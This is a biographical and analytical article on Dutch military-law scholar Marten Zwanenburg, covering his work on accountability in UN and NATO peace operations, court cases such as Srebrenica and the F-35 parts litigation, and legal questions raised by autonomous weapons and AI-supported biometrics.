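# Marten Zwanenburg: Dutch government legal adviser and scholar of military law

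## Who is Marten Zwanenburg, and what does a government legal adviser do?

Marten Zwanenburg is a Dutch international lawyer who holds two chairs in military law, at the University of Amsterdam and the Netherlands Defence Academy, where the Dutch armed forces educate their officers. Zwanenburg also worked as a lawyer for the Dutch government for close to two decades, first at the Ministry of Defence and then at the Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Throughout, Zwanenburg has worked on much the same questions: what the law requires of soldiers on operations and who is responsible when they break it.

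Anyone reading about autonomous weapons (those that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action) will eventually come across Marten Zwanenburg's name. The University of Amsterdam's list of Zwanenburg's publications includes a co-written 2005 workshop paper on software agents and the choice of targets, published nine years before states began discussing such weapons at the United Nations, and a co-written 2025 policy brief on controlling military AI. In March 2026, two doctoral candidates co-supervised by Zwanenburg defended dissertations on AI in war, a week apart, according to the Amsterdam Center for International Law's *LACMO news* (2026). That same month, the Dutch current affairs programme EenVandaag asked Zwanenburg to explain the rules on self-steering drones.

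### Leiden and the two ministries

Zwanenburg studied international and civil law at Leiden University and earned a doctorate there on 26 February 2004. The thesis, *Accountability under International Humanitarian Law*, examines who is accountable for breaches of the law of war in peace operations led by the United Nations or NATO. It was published as *Accountability of Peace Support Operations*, which won the 2006 Paul Reuter Prize of the International Committee of the Red Cross, the Geneva organisation that acts as guardian of the law of war. The jury singled out the book's wealth of legal material, including the practice of states and organisations.

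Zwanenburg was already a government lawyer by the time of the doctorate. According to the University of Amsterdam, Zwanenburg was a senior legal adviser in the Ministry of Defence's legal department from 2002 to 2013, then legal counsel in the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' legal department from 2014 until the Amsterdam appointment in 2021. The university also lists Zwanenburg as a professor at the Defence Academy since 2019.

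Zwanenburg has twice combined academic and government work, first by finishing a thesis on the accountability of peacekeepers while working for a ministry that deploys them, and then by serving as both a professor and a government lawyer between 2019 and 2021. This is less unusual in military law than elsewhere, because the field is small and its practitioners and scholars are often the same people. *The Leuven Manual project* (2019), from the International Society for Military Law and the Law of War, lists the international experts who drew up a manual on the law of peace operations. Zwanenburg appears under the Ministry of Foreign Affairs, alongside university professors and serving officers.

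### The law in question

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict, limits how parties may fight and protects people who take no part in the fighting. Its main treaties are the four Geneva Conventions of 1949 and the Additional Protocols of 1977. It applies to both sides, whoever started the war, and a breach by one side does not release the other. Zwanenburg describes IHL as a compromise, saying in the 2024 University of Amsterdam interview *International humanitarian law and the conflict between Hamas and Israel* that law that left civilians unprotected would not deserve the word "humanitarian", while states would not accept law that made warfare impossible. Civilian deaths therefore do not automatically mean that someone has broken the law.

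Two of its rules govern nearly every attack. Distinction requires attackers to aim only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. Proportionality applies when the target is lawful, and prohibits the attack if the civilian harm the commander expects would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Both the harm and the advantage are assessed on what the commander knew or should have known beforehand.

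On the night of 2 to 3 June 2015, Dutch aircraft bombed a site in Hawija, in northern Iraq, where the Islamic State group made car bombs. Kanetake notes in *The Hawija airstrike* that it was one of about 34,000 strikes in a campaign led by the United States. A bomb factory is a military objective, so distinction is easy to apply here, but proportionality is much harder. Someone had to estimate how far the explosives stored inside would carry the blast into the surrounding streets, and then weigh that against the value of having fewer car bombs in the war. The explosives did go off, and dozens of civilians died. The legal question depends on the estimate and on whether a careful commander would have made a better one, so the death toll does not settle it. Zwanenburg says this is why outsiders, including professors, often cannot tell whether an attack was proportionate, and why independent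 investigations matter.

A third duty, which lawyers call a weapons review, applies long before any attack. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether its use would break international law in some or all circumstances. With an ordinary bomb, the reviewer assesses the bomb and a commander later assesses the target. These stages are harder to separate with an autonomous weapon, because the reviewer must ask whether people will still be able to judge the target. In 2015 the Dutch government put questions about such weapons to two official advisory bodies, the AIV and CAVV. Their joint report, *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2015), also addressed a UN expert's call for a moratorium on developing fully autonomous weapons.

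### Advising, and deciding

"Legal adviser" covers at least two jobs in the Dutch system. Zwanenburg held the one at the ministry, where lawyers work mostly on general questions and on texts that other people will apply. One example is the *Handboek Humanitair Oorlogsrecht*, the Dutch military's handbook of IHL. The legal department of the Ministerie van Defensie wrote it, with help from academics and practitioners, to guide training, doctrine, planning and the conduct of operations.

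The other job is that of the military lawyer who advises a commander during an operation. Additional Protocol I obliges states to have such advisers available. Zwanenburg (2022), in *The role of military legal advisers in targeting*, draws on the experience of Dutch advisers in two campaigns, the NATO-led mission in Afghanistan (ISAF) and the American-led operation against Islamic State (OIR). The article's main finding is that Dutch advisers do much the same work as their colleagues in other armed forces. Better communications have brought the lawyer closer to the moment of decision, but the commander still makes the decision.

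NATO doctrine treats targeting as a cycle that runs from the commander's objectives, through the selection of targets and means, to the commander's decision, the attack and an assessment afterwards. Legal questions arise at most of these stages. *The Law of Targeting* works through them in their usual order in eight situations, with the help of experienced advisers from the United States, Israel, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. The first question is what kind of conflict this is, because the answer determines which rules apply. The next are whether the target is a military objective, what precautions the attacker must take, and whether the expected civilian harm is excessive. A lawyer who first sees a plan at this last question can do little except object to it, whereas one who was there when the staff picked the target can suggest a different hour or a smaller bomb.

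If the commander decides, the lawyer cannot veto the decision. The adviser tells the commander where the legal limits lie and what may follow from crossing them, and the commander considers that alongside the rest of the staff's advice. A commander who goes ahead despite a recorded warning will find it hard to claim ignorance later before a court or an inquiry. In practice, the adviser's influence presumably depends a good deal on whether the commander listens, and Zwanenburg calls the relationship between the two vital. According to the article, the lawyer also needs to know the mission, the available weapons and how a headquarters works, as well as the law.

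Dutch advisers have two further problems because Dutch forces normally fight in coalitions. The first is that the partners do not all have the same treaty obligations, and they sometimes read shared obligations differently, so a strike may be lawful for one state but not for its partner. Coalitions often handle this by letting each state refuse missions for its own forces. The second is that a Dutch lawyer may have to judge a target using intelligence that another state gathered. The article leaves open the "thorny question" of how far to trust it. This seems to be the harder problem, because partners can see when they disagree about the law, but a wrong civilian count in another state's file looks the same as a correct one.

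The division of labour between lawyer and commander also matters for autonomous weapons, because it assumes that a person makes the decision and can be advised. Mark Roorda, a researcher in Zwanenburg's Amsterdam group, builds on this assumption in *NATO's targeting process*. Roorda concludes that weapons that carry out targeting tasks without direct human input can be lawful in many situations, provided that the state follows steps like those in NATO's doctrine and that humans still make the critical decisions about when and how to use the weapon in the conditions at the time. On this view, the lawyer advises earlier, when someone decides to send the system out. It is fair to ask whether a proportionality judgement made that far ahead keeps its value, and much of the wider dispute about autonomous weapons is over this question.

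### The Amsterdam chair

The full title of the chair is professor of Military Law, in particular Law During Military Operations. The university set it up jointly with the Ministry of Defence and with its support; the university's announcement gives no sum or conditions. The chair covers new methods and means of warfare, developments in the places where armed forces operate, and the role of the international law of military operations. This body of law includes IHL, the legal basis for sending troops, and the orders that turn law into instructions for soldiers. In a lecture, Zwanenburg's predecessor, Terry Gill, compared it to the "flux capacitor" in the *Back to the Future* films, the part the machine cannot run without, though he conceded that the comparison might seem overblown.

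The holder of the chair also leads a research group, Law of Armed Conflict and Military Operations (LACMO). The Amsterdam Center for International Law's *Law of Armed Conflict and Military Operations* page lists "weapons of the future and the law of the past" as one of the group's five themes, and several of its doctoral projects have been on military AI. By October 2022 its network included more than twenty research groups at universities and military academies in Europe, North America, Asia and the Pacific. The Center uses the word "autonomous" to describe LACMO's place within the Center, not its relationship to the ministry.

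### Ministry support and public positions

The ministry supports one of Zwanenburg's chairs and runs the academy that houses the other. According to the Amsterdam Center for International Law's *LACMO news* (2024), the ministry's Chief Information Officer commissioned a report on the armed forces in the information environment from Zwanenburg and two colleagues, Paul Ducheine and Peter Pijpers. Zwanenburg has also lectured for the ministry on targeting and on data. These ties are not hidden and do not prove bias, but they raise the question of whether a professor in this position can tell the Dutch State that it is wrong.

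Some of his public work does little to answer that question. In 2021 Zwanenburg and Ducheine published *Hoogleraren reageren op artikel over oorlogsrecht* ("Professors respond to article on the law of war") on the website of the Defence Academy's faculty. Ducheine is a military lawyer and brigadier general who, according to the University of Amsterdam, also held posts at both institutions. The two professors may be right, but they have the same ties and were answering a critic on their employer's website, which would not reassure a sceptic.

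Cases in which the State was a party are more useful. In November 2022 the district court in The Hague ruled on a claim against the Dutch State by relatives of people who died in fighting in the Chora district of Afghanistan in 2007. The fighting took place while Zwanenburg worked at the Ministry of Defence. *Dutch Judgment on IHL Compliance in Chora District, Afghanistan* (Zwanenburg, 2022) aims to give foreign readers an overview of the judgment. Zwanenburg and the doctoral candidate Jonathan Kwik also described it for a yearbook, in the *Netherlands report 2022*. Writing about an awkward case against a former employer counts for something, though what he wrote is mainly description.

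The commentary on F-35 parts concerns a court case over spare parts for Israel's fighters, which were leaving a warehouse in the Netherlands under a 2016 general licence. Civil society organisations sued to stop the exports, and in February 2024 the Court of Appeal in The Hague ordered a halt. The State appealed, and on 3 October 2025 the Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2025) told the minister to reassess the licence within six weeks and determine whether it posed a clear risk of serious violations of IHL. But the court also held that neither the Arms Trade Treaty nor the EU's rules on arms exports oblige a state to reassess a licence when new information comes to light. A state that chooses to reassess must use the criteria in those instruments.

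Zwanenburg and Joop Voetelink, a colleague in the research group, criticised that reasoning in *A Judicial Compromise* (Verfassungsblog, 2025). Under treaty law, judges must take account of how the parties apply a treaty in practice if this shows that they agree on its meaning. The Supreme Court counted legal literature as part of that practice. One of Zwanenburg and Voetelink's objections is that scholars do not normally apply treaties and do not act for states.

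Their larger point concerns the duty to reassess a licence. Under the Arms Trade Treaty, a state with new relevant information is only "encouraged to reassess", which does not by itself create a duty. The Court of Appeal nevertheless found one, based on the treaty's purpose and Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions, which requires states to "ensure respect" for the Conventions by others. The Supreme Court relied on the wording and drafting history and did not visibly consider Article 1, an obligation on which Zwanenburg had published an article in 2021. The authors argue that a different approach could have led to a partly different outcome, which puts them plainly at odds with the State on this point.

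In the second half of the commentary, they side with the State. They write that decisions on arms exports are political and that the government answers for them to Parliament, so a court should ask only whether the minister could reasonably have decided as he or she did. This is a respectable position, and the Supreme Court shares it. But they also report that the deliveries at first drew little attention in Parliament after 7 October 2023, and they call it "perhaps fortunate" that a change in the law in 2020 had let civil society organisations sue. Parliament's oversight is a weak reason for judges to hold back if Parliament was paying little attention.

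Zwanenburg has been fairly blunt about both Israel and Hamas over Gaza. In the Amsterdam Center for International Law's *Questions about the armed conflict between Israel and Hamas* (2023), an October interview, Zwanenburg called Hamas's killing and hostage-taking a serious violation and said that Israel was also violating IHL by closing off Gaza. The Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een rondetafelgesprek* (2023) records a round table with members of parliament a month later, where Zwanenburg argued that Gaza was still occupied territory because Israel controlled what went in and out, and that Israel therefore had to supply food and medicine itself where they ran short. The chairman pointed out that Gill, who has held the same chair as Zwanenburg, had just published the opposite view. Their disagreement on one of the most contested questions of the war makes a ministry line seem unlikely.

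Göran Sluiter, professor of international criminal law at Amsterdam, seemed to Zwanenburg to suggest that the protection of civilians gets too little attention when experts from the Defence Academy explain a war to the public. In the 2024 interview, Zwanenburg disagreed, also on behalf of Gill and Ducheine. Either Sluiter or Zwanenburg could support his view with an example from that interview. Zwanenburg faulted a report by the UN human rights office for suggesting that proportionality forbids "extensive" civilian harm, when the accepted test is whether the harm is excessive. His correction is right, and it also allows an attacker more leeway. Earlier in the interview, though, he had said that Israel did not seem to be meeting its obligation under the Geneva Conventions to let in enough aid.

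## What did the Leiden doctoral work argue about peace operations?

Zwanenburg's thesis examines who is responsible when soldiers in a peace support operation break IHL, for example by killing a prisoner. These operations are military missions to keep or restore peace, and the thesis deals with those under United Nations or NATO command. Responsibility is much less clear in these operations than when a soldier fights for his own government, because his state has lent him to the mission. The organisation may be responsible, or the state that sent him (the troop-contributing state), or both.

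Zwanenburg wrote most of the thesis at Leiden between 1998 and 2002. The standard work on the subject, by Finn Seyersted, dated from 1966, when only the UN ran peace operations. Later writers had mostly asked whether international humanitarian law applied to peacekeepers, while Zwanenburg examined what follows when peacekeepers break it. The thesis does not cover the criminal liability of individual soldiers or, therefore, the International Criminal Court.

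The thesis also distinguishes international responsibility from accountability. International responsibility is a legal concept that applies when an act counts as that of a state or organisation and breaches one of its obligations. Accountability is wider, and includes legal responsibility as well as political, administrative and financial ways of making those with power answer for its use. Zwanenburg takes this scheme from a committee of the International Law Association, a private body of lawyers, and proposes one institution for responsibility and another for accountability.

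In a hypothetical case, a state lends a battalion to a UN force. One of its soldiers stops a farmer at a checkpoint, holds him for several days without good reason, and then shoots him dead, though he poses no threat.

### Whose act was it?

Lawyers call this first step attribution. In 2001 the International Law Commission (ILC), the UN body that codifies international law, drafted a rule for states that lend each other officials or troops. If those personnel act under the borrowing state's authority, their conduct counts as that state's own. Zwanenburg applies the rule to the UN by analogy. The best evidence is that, after its operation in the Congo in the 1960s, the UN acknowledged responsibility for harm its troops had done to foreigners and paid lump sums to their governments.

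A state that lends troops normally signs an agreement giving the UN command over them. Zwanenburg argues that this creates a presumption that the troops' acts are the UN's. Evidence that their own government was in fact directing them can overturn the presumption, even if that government gave no express orders. If the UN and the government gave joint instructions, the resulting act belongs to both.

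In the thesis, Zwanenburg illustrates this with Srebrenica, the Bosnian enclave where a Dutch UN battalion, Dutchbat, was stationed in July 1995. Bosnian Serb forces took the enclave that month and then killed thousands of men and boys. Zwanenburg writes that if the Dutch government had told Dutchbat how to respond to the removal of the population, Dutchbat's conduct would have been attributable to the Netherlands, even though the UN was formally in command. He presents this as a hypothetical and notes that the government denied giving any such instructions. By then he was working for the Ministry of Defence.

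The Italian lawyer Luigi Condorelli rejected the presumption, arguing that a contingent's conduct belongs to both the UN and the sending state, since each contingent keeps a national commander. Zwanenburg answers with a 2002 directive of the Dutch Chief of Defence Staff, under which the national commander mainly passes on information and checks that the international commander stays within the agreement. The directive is a good answer for the Netherlands, but it isn't evidence of what other countries' commanders do. The thesis itself quotes a UN report on Somalia, according to which some contingents nominally under UN command followed orders from their capitals.

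In 1971 the Institut de Droit International, a learned society, debated how much control is enough. Its rapporteur proposed *haute direction*, a form of overall direction shown by such things as how the commander was appointed. Roberto Ago objected that the deciding factors are real control and the source of the instructions. Zwanenburg sides with Ago, a choice that became important later.

It also matters whether the soldier was on duty. The UN is responsible if he shot the farmer while acting as a peacekeeper, even against orders, but not if he did it off duty, in a private capacity. The rule for ordinary armies is stricter, and a state is responsible for everything members of its armed forces do. Zwanenburg thinks this rule does not apply to the UN, because a UN commander cannot discipline the troops as a national commander can. His position is coherent, but it seems to leave the family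 of a man murdered by an off-duty peacekeeper with no one to hold responsible except the murderer.

A state could also be held responsible for its own decision to lend the troops. The legal basis is the duty to "ensure respect" for the Geneva Conventions, which also came up in the F-35 case. Zwanenburg argues that a state may breach this duty if it hands over untrained or undisciplined soldiers, or hands over any soldiers without adequate guarantees that the organisation will respect IHL. He qualifies the argument with "arguably" and admits that hardly any practice supports the theory.

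The same reasoning applies to NATO if NATO is a legal person with its own rights and duties. NATO officials tended to deny that it was where IHL was concerned. Zwanenburg thinks it is, and points out that the denial is hard to reconcile with NATO's apologies in Bosnia and Croatia, including one for a Bosnian flag that British soldiers had stolen.

### Did the soldier break humanitarian law?

The UN and NATO cannot join the Geneva Conventions, which are open only to states, so Zwanenburg looks to customary law, the unwritten rules that come from what states generally do and accept as law. He argues that an organization that has legal personality and deploys armed force takes on the duties that go with using force. The UN was slow to accept this. It first promised to observe the "principles and spirit" of the conventions, and the Secretary-General did not issue a bulletin listing "principles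 and rules" for UN forces until 1999.

Zwanenburg concedes in the thesis that the Security Council may depart from IHL when it acts under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which covers threats to peace, as long as it does so expressly. This does not apply to a small class of rules from which no one may depart.

IHL also applies only in an armed conflict. The fighting must reach a certain intensity, and the opponent must be a state or an organised armed group. In practice the threshold for UN forces seemed rather high, since the UN does not appear to have regarded its troops in Somalia as combatants, even when the fighting involved heavy armour. Once a force crosses the threshold, Zwanenburg would apply the more extensive rules for wars between states, even against a militia. The usual reason for the more limited rules on internal wars is respect for state sovereignty, and the UN is not sovereign.

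If the battalion at the checkpoint was at war with a militia, detaining the farmer without grounds and killing him breach IHL. If the district was quiet, IHL does not apply and the family has to rely on human rights law. This limits the thesis. Zwanenburg found only one case in the practice he examined, the Congo, in which the response seemed to rest on a breach of IHL. In the criminal investigations into Dutchbat, the Dutch public prosecutor held that IHL did not apply.

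### What the family can ask for, and from whom

A breach has legal consequences whether or not anyone claims them. While the farmer is alive and detained, the UN must release him. After his death, it owes full reparation, which can include compensation, an apology and punishment of the soldier.

If a peacekeeper is tried, his own state will try him, because states lend troops on that condition. In Zwanenburg's view, the UN has delegated the punishment to that state and should check that it happens. He does not treat such a trial as an admission that the state is responsible. He rejects a UN official's argument that the organisation's legal nature prevented it from trying soldiers itself, since the Security Council had already created criminal tribunals for Yugoslavia and Rwanda. He attributes the absence of a UN court for peacekeepers to politics.

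The farmer's family would struggle to bring a claim. The farmer's government could take up the case, but it may not want to quarrel with the UN, and Somalia had no government for a time. National courts will generally find that the UN is immune, and human rights courts have no jurisdiction over international organisations. That leaves the UN's local claims review boards, which consist entirely of UN staff, do not publish their decisions and deal with private-law claims such as traffic accidents. A senior UN official told Zwanenburg in 2002 that the boards had never dealt with a violation of international humanitarian law.

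The thesis proposes two new bodies for the UN and two for NATO:

- **A permanent claims commission.** The UN's model agreement with host states already provided for a claims commission in each operation, but no one had ever set one up. Zwanenburg's version would be permanent and independent, with its own investigators. It could hear claims under IHL against both the organisation and the troop-contributing states, and order remedies other than money.
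- **An ombudsperson.** This office would take complaints from anyone in the host state, and from organisations acting for people too frightened to complain. It would publish its findings. The UN or the state would have to reply but would not have to obey.

The farmer's widow could ask the commission to decide whether the UN owed her anything. She could also ask the ombudsperson to look into why a soldier was able to hold a man for days without anyone noticing.

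Zwanenburg calls parts of this "revolutionary" and did not expect it to be adopted easily. When the Secretary-General suggested ombudsmen for peacekeeping operations in 1999, no delegation spoke in favour of the idea in the Security Council. The Dutch government declined to lobby for a central claims commission, although an official Dutch advisory committee had recommended one.

### The prize and Sari's review

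The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) presented the Paul Reuter Prize at its Geneva headquarters on 23 May 2006 (ICRC photo archive, 2006). The jury mentioned the range of legal material and the timeliness of the subject, as it expected the number of peace support operations to grow.

Aurel Sari reviewed the book in the *European Journal of International Law* the same year. Brill, the book's publisher, quotes Sari as welcoming its clear and "highly accessible" account of the law, and its attention to the concurrent responsibility of troop-contributing states, which few others had discussed. Publishers tend to quote the favourable parts of reviews, so these excerpts may not reflect Sari's full assessment.

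One objection to the book is that much of its argument rests on analogy with rules written for states, because there was little practice involving the UN and almost none involving NATO. Zwanenburg acknowledges this and warns against drawing general conclusions about international organisations from peace operations alone. Another objection is that, under the presumption, victims must prove what communications took place between a ministry and its troops, although they are the people least likely to have the documents.

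### Behrami, the ILC and Srebrenica

The first big test went against Zwanenburg's approach. In *Behrami and Saramati* (2007), the European Court of Human Rights considered two complaints from Kosovo. The first concerned two boys who had found an unexploded cluster bomblet, which killed one and badly injured the other. The second came from a man whom KFOR, the NATO-led force, had detained for months. The Court found that the Security Council, which had authorised the force, had "ultimate authority and control", and it attributed KFOR's detentions to the UN. It then declared the complaints inadmissible because it has no jurisdiction over the UN.

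By the thesis's reasoning, the detention would have been an act of NATO, or of a state if that state was actually in charge. The Court's test looks much like the *haute direction* that Ago had objected to in 1971. Under *Behrami*, the UN would have been responsible for the soldier in the invented case if he had served in KFOR, even though it did not command him.

The ILC took the opposite view in its 2011 articles on the responsibility of international organisations. Under Article 7, the conduct of lent troops is the act of the organisation that borrows them if it "exercises effective control over that conduct". According to the commentary, operational control seems more significant than ultimate control. This is close to what Zwanenburg had argued from Ago's position. The ILC also treats it as exceptional for states to be responsible merely because they are members of an organisation, and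 presumes that any such responsibility is secondary. Zwanenburg had found in his thesis that practice supported secondary responsibility at most.

The ILC's commentary gives Zwanenburg less support on a state's continuing power to discipline and prosecute its troops. It says that this power may affect attribution, whereas the thesis says that it is not a form of direction and control. Article 7 did not end the argument. *Responsibility regimes for international peace operations* (2023) has headings on the "vexed topic" of effective control and on international organisations' opposition to the article.

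The Dutch courts later ruled on a situation that the thesis had treated as hypothetical. In September 2013 the Supreme Court of the Netherlands upheld rulings that the State was responsible for the deaths of three men whom Dutchbat had sent away from its compound at Srebrenica. The court found that the State had exercised effective control because the government in The Hague had become closely involved in evacuation decisions after the enclave fell. It added that international law allows the same conduct to be attributed to both the UN and a state.

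In July 2019 the Supreme Court ruled on a larger case, brought by the Mothers of Srebrenica. It held the State liable for not giving about 350 men the choice to stay in the compound, but only for 10 per cent of the damage, because it thought they would have had little chance of surviving there. It did not hold the State responsible for what Dutchbat had done earlier, under UN command. That division fits very well with the thesis's view that the UN is responsible by default and the state is responsible for the period and the decisions in which it took part.

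The judgments give less support to the thesis's focus on IHL. The claimants won mainly on human rights grounds, in the courts of the state that had sent the troops, and Zwanenburg had not expected much from human rights law or those courts. But he was right about the UN, whose immunity the Supreme Court upheld in 2012 and the European Court accepted in 2013. The first relatives to win had waited eighteen years for a final judgment, which suggests that the presumption is hard to overturn.

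### What Zwanenburg has argued since

Zwanenburg's next large contribution on the subject was to a collective work, the *Leuven Manual on the International Law Applicable to Peace Operations* (Gill, Fleck and colleagues, 2017). The manual sets out the law in about 400 pages, with separate chapters on responsibility, claims by third parties and individual criminal liability. Sari, the book's reviewer, was among the experts alongside Zwanenburg, and the International Society for Military Law and the Law of War's *Composition of the Group of Experts & Observers* also names observers from the UN, the African Union and the Red Cross. Because there were some thirty participants, no single rule in the manual can safely be attributed to Zwanenburg. Amoroso and Vestner (2019), in *Book Review*, recommended the manual for every bookshelf on peace operations.

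The one view in the manual that Zwanenburg rejects concerns why human rights law binds a UN force. *UN Peace Operations, International Humanitarian Law and International Human Rights Law* (Zwanenburg, 2022) cites the manual for the view that the force is bound because the states that lend the troops are bound. Zwanenburg objects that the UN is a legal person separate from its members, and that lent troops become part of a UN organ. The relevant obligations are therefore the UN's own, and they come from customary law. The chapter keeps the presumption from 2004 that a contingent's conduct is the UN's unless the sending state controlled the particular conduct.

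Zwanenburg has since changed position on Article 1(3) of the UN Charter, which concerns promoting human rights. In the thesis, Zwanenburg read it as an obligation on the UN itself that arguably extended to IHL. In the 2022 chapter, Zwanenburg calls the provision "programmatic", says that it concerns respect for human rights by states, and finds that reading it as an obligation on the UN stretches the rules of treaty interpretation too far. The newer view is probably safer, and adopting it changes little because the argument from customary law leads to the same result.

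The chapter also explains why the old questions have become more pressing. In 2017, two-thirds of UN peacekeepers were serving where a conflict was still going on, and what the UN calls malicious acts killed 59 members of its operations. A force that has to fight is more likely to become a party to the conflict, in which case IHL applies to it. Zwanenburg (2016) had already called the protection of civilians controversial in practice, especially for peacekeepers, in *Some Thoughts on Legal Obligations for UN Peacekeeping Operations to Protect Civilians*. Zwanenburg wrote this blog post in a personal capacity while at the Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

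The most recent of these pieces is an essay for the Dutch UN association marking the seventy-fifth anniversary of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. It is nearly as critical of the UN as the thesis was. Zwanenburg writes that people in Haiti, Kosovo and elsewhere who say that UN operations violated their rights have received nothing, while the UN refuses to waive its immunity. He counts the Dutchbat cases among the few successes, but warns that states may become less willing to lend troops if courts increasingly hold them responsible while the UN stays immune. The thesis had made a similar point about the risk of making member states responsible.

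Zwanenburg now proposes more modest remedies. He asks for a Secretary-General's bulletin on human rights, like the 1999 one on IHL, and for the claims commissions that the UN's model agreement has always provided for, with wider powers and proper staff. The essay does not mention an ombudsperson or a commission with jurisdiction over troop-contributing states. He had partly anticipated this change in his thesis, where he wrote that a claims commission would need less power over states if other bodies did more to hold them to their own obligations.

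## How did Zwanenburg come to work on autonomous weapons?

In 2005, the year after the doctorate, Zwanenburg co-wrote a nine-page workshop paper with Hans Boddens Hosang, a colleague in the Ministry of Defence's legal department, and Niek Wijngaards, who worked at a Dutch research laboratory of Thales, the defence and electronics company. *Humans, Agents and International Humanitarian Law* examines what happens to the rule of distinction, which it calls discrimination, when armed forces leave part of the choice of targets to software. The paper lists Zwanenburg first, but the University of Amsterdam lists Boddens Hosang first, so the order of names is weak evidence of who wrote what.

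Lawyers who studied such software were then mostly interested in commercial questions, such as whether a program could conclude a contract. The three authors pointed out that a court can void a contract and a buyer can return goods, but nobody can undo a death. They also had practical reasons for looking at war. Soldiers who break IHL using software may be prosecuted, as may people who supply the means for a war crime. A state that must review new weapons also has good reason not to buy one that would lead to violations.

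### What "agent" meant

The authors used "agent" to mean an autonomous entity that interacts with other agents and with the objects and services around it. An agent could exist on the Internet, move between computers or have a robot's body. Their everyday examples were programs that buy books and robots that play football.

They saw three jobs for agents in the armed forces, and a single agent could do more than one. The first was to provide information by filtering and combining reports for a commander who had too many, much as a program on the Internet finds the lowest price for a product. The second was to make decisions, which meant drawing up goals, plans and schedules that a commander could use. The third was to carry out actions, including firing weapons. In 2005 human operators still controlled armed drones from a distance, but the authors expected the next generation to be fully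 autonomous.

As people now use the term, only an agent that executes actions could be an autonomous weapon system. The paper gives at least as much attention to agents that inform a commander, and that topic is still relevant. Klaudia Klonowska's dissertation, one of the two from Amsterdam in March 2026, is about AI systems that support military decisions and leave the attack to people.

### Flight 655

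On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian speedboats in the Persian Gulf, where it was protecting American shipping during the Iran-Iraq War. In the confusion the crew mistook an approaching aircraft for an Iranian F-14 fighter descending on the ship, marked it as hostile and shot it down. It was Iran Air flight 655, an Airbus flying from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, and all of the roughly 290 people aboard died.

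The Vincennes's combat system, Aegis, could track hundreds of contacts and engage targets with more or less autonomy, depending on the threat. Its designers had the open ocean in mind and did not expect civilian traffic during a battle. The main displays showed contacts and their tracks. To see an aircraft's altitude or speed, an operator had to call up a separate screen, which did not show how fast the figures were changing. Operators had to calculate that themselves during a surface battle.

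The identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which picks up identification signals from aircraft, caused the most trouble. Operators aimed it by setting a "sensor gate" at a contact's position. Unless they moved the gate by hand, the equipment kept relaying data from the old position after the contact had moved. The crew therefore confused the airliner, which was sending a civilian signal, with an F-14 on the runway at Bandar Abbas, which was sending a military one. Investigators also found "scenario fulfilment", in which the operators expected an attack and read the data to fit, and too much trust in the technology.

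Zwanenburg and colleagues use the case for a thought experiment. They imagine Aegis with more of each kind of agent than it had in 1988 and ask whether the result would have been acceptable under IHL. They do not reopen the investigation or judge the crew.

### More information and less excuse

The paper first argues that the law leaves less room for mistakes made in the confusion of battle as a commander's information improves. If an agent had put the airliner's civilian signal on the main display, the captain would have been less likely to fire, but would have had a much weaker defence for firing anyway.

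A filter may also leave out information that the law requires a commander to consider. The authors try to specify a good filter for the Vincennes but fail. In 1988, a good filter would have shown the IFF signal. After 11 September 2001, when hijackers used airliners as weapons, a civilian signal proves less, and an aircraft's speed and whether it is climbing might matter more. The information that separates a civilian aircraft from a lawful target changes with the circumstances, so no single filter works in every case.

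Coalitions make this worse, because one agent may filter information for commanders whose states have different obligations. The paper predicted that most military agents in multinational operations would be American, and the United States has not ratified Additional Protocol I. The United States also counts objects that sustain an enemy's war effort as military objectives, while many other states want a closer link to the fighting. The paper does not connect these two points, but together they suggest that a filter built on the wider definition could offer a commander targets that the commander's own state regards as civilian, without any sign that the list reflects a legal choice.

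### Would the machine have done better?

The authors concede that Aegis in autonomous mode might have spared flight 655, since the system had information that its operators missed. But they ask whether the same system would have engaged the aircraft hijacked on 11 September, and how it could have reached a legally defensible decision.

Minimising the number of deaths is not enough here, because a program that did only that would ignore the question of distinction and replace proportionality with its own calculation. The example is a little awkward because, as the authors note, IHL applies only in armed conflict, and it is debatable whether there was one that morning. It still shows that two airliners that look much the same on a radar screen can call for opposite decisions, depending on what is happening elsewhere.

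The authors conclude from this that more automation on the Vincennes would only have moved the dilemma from the captain and crew to the system's designers and engineers. They argue that decisions about targets raise legal problems specific to each case, which "may defy resolution by autonomous agents on the basis of pre-determined 'blanket' criteria". They do not propose a ban, and they think it impossible to operate a complex weapons platform in modern battle without extensive automation. They also quote the American scholar Michael Schmitt on the value of human "eyes on target" as a check on the technology.

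The Vincennes is a strange case to support this conclusion, because the fatal mistakes were human. It is also not obviously bad to shift a dilemma to an engineer, who has months to think and isn't under fire. But the engineer has to resolve it without knowing where the ship will be. In 2015 the AIV and CAVV, much like Roorda, placed the decisive moment with the commander who activates the weapon and at least knows the circumstances. That seems closer to right for a weapon with known limits, but it helps only if the commander can foresee how the weapon will behave.

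### From written rules to trained systems

The objection to "blanket" criteria assumes that somebody writes them. A designer in 2005 might have decided that a civilian signal outweighs a suspicious course, and a lawyer could have read that rule and objected to it. Machine-learning systems get their criteria from examples. Their designers choose the data and the type of model but may be unable to state the resulting rule. The dilemma still moves to the designers, as the 2005 paper predicted, but their answer to it is now contained in a collection of images or signals, where a lawyer will find it harder to inspect.

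Zwanenburg's most recent long work on such systems concerns biometrics, the automated recognition of people by features such as the face, voice or gait. In *Legal Issues Arising From the Military Use of AI-Supported Biometrics*, Zwanenburg (2026) finds that AI mostly amplifies legal problems that biometrics already had, except that AI makes mistakes in different ways from people. Drawing on work by Jonathan Kwik, Zwanenburg lists the causes of these mistakes, including "out-of-distribution" errors, which arise when the data a system receives differ from the data it learned from. Engineers call it drift when the two matched at first but later diverged.

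Aegis in the Persian Gulf was something like what is now called an out-of-distribution failure. Its designers had prepared it for an empty ocean, and the navy used it in a crowded shipping lane. The 2005 worry about fixed criteria still applies to trained systems, because they generalise from past data. Zwanenburg quotes Taylor Woodcock, the other Amsterdam doctoral candidate of March 2026, on how a system may be highly accurate only under conditions identical to those in its training data. This is a serious problem for armed forces, since military data are scarce and one operation seldom resembles the next. For example, a face-recognition system trained mainly on white faces is likely to do worse during an operation in Africa.

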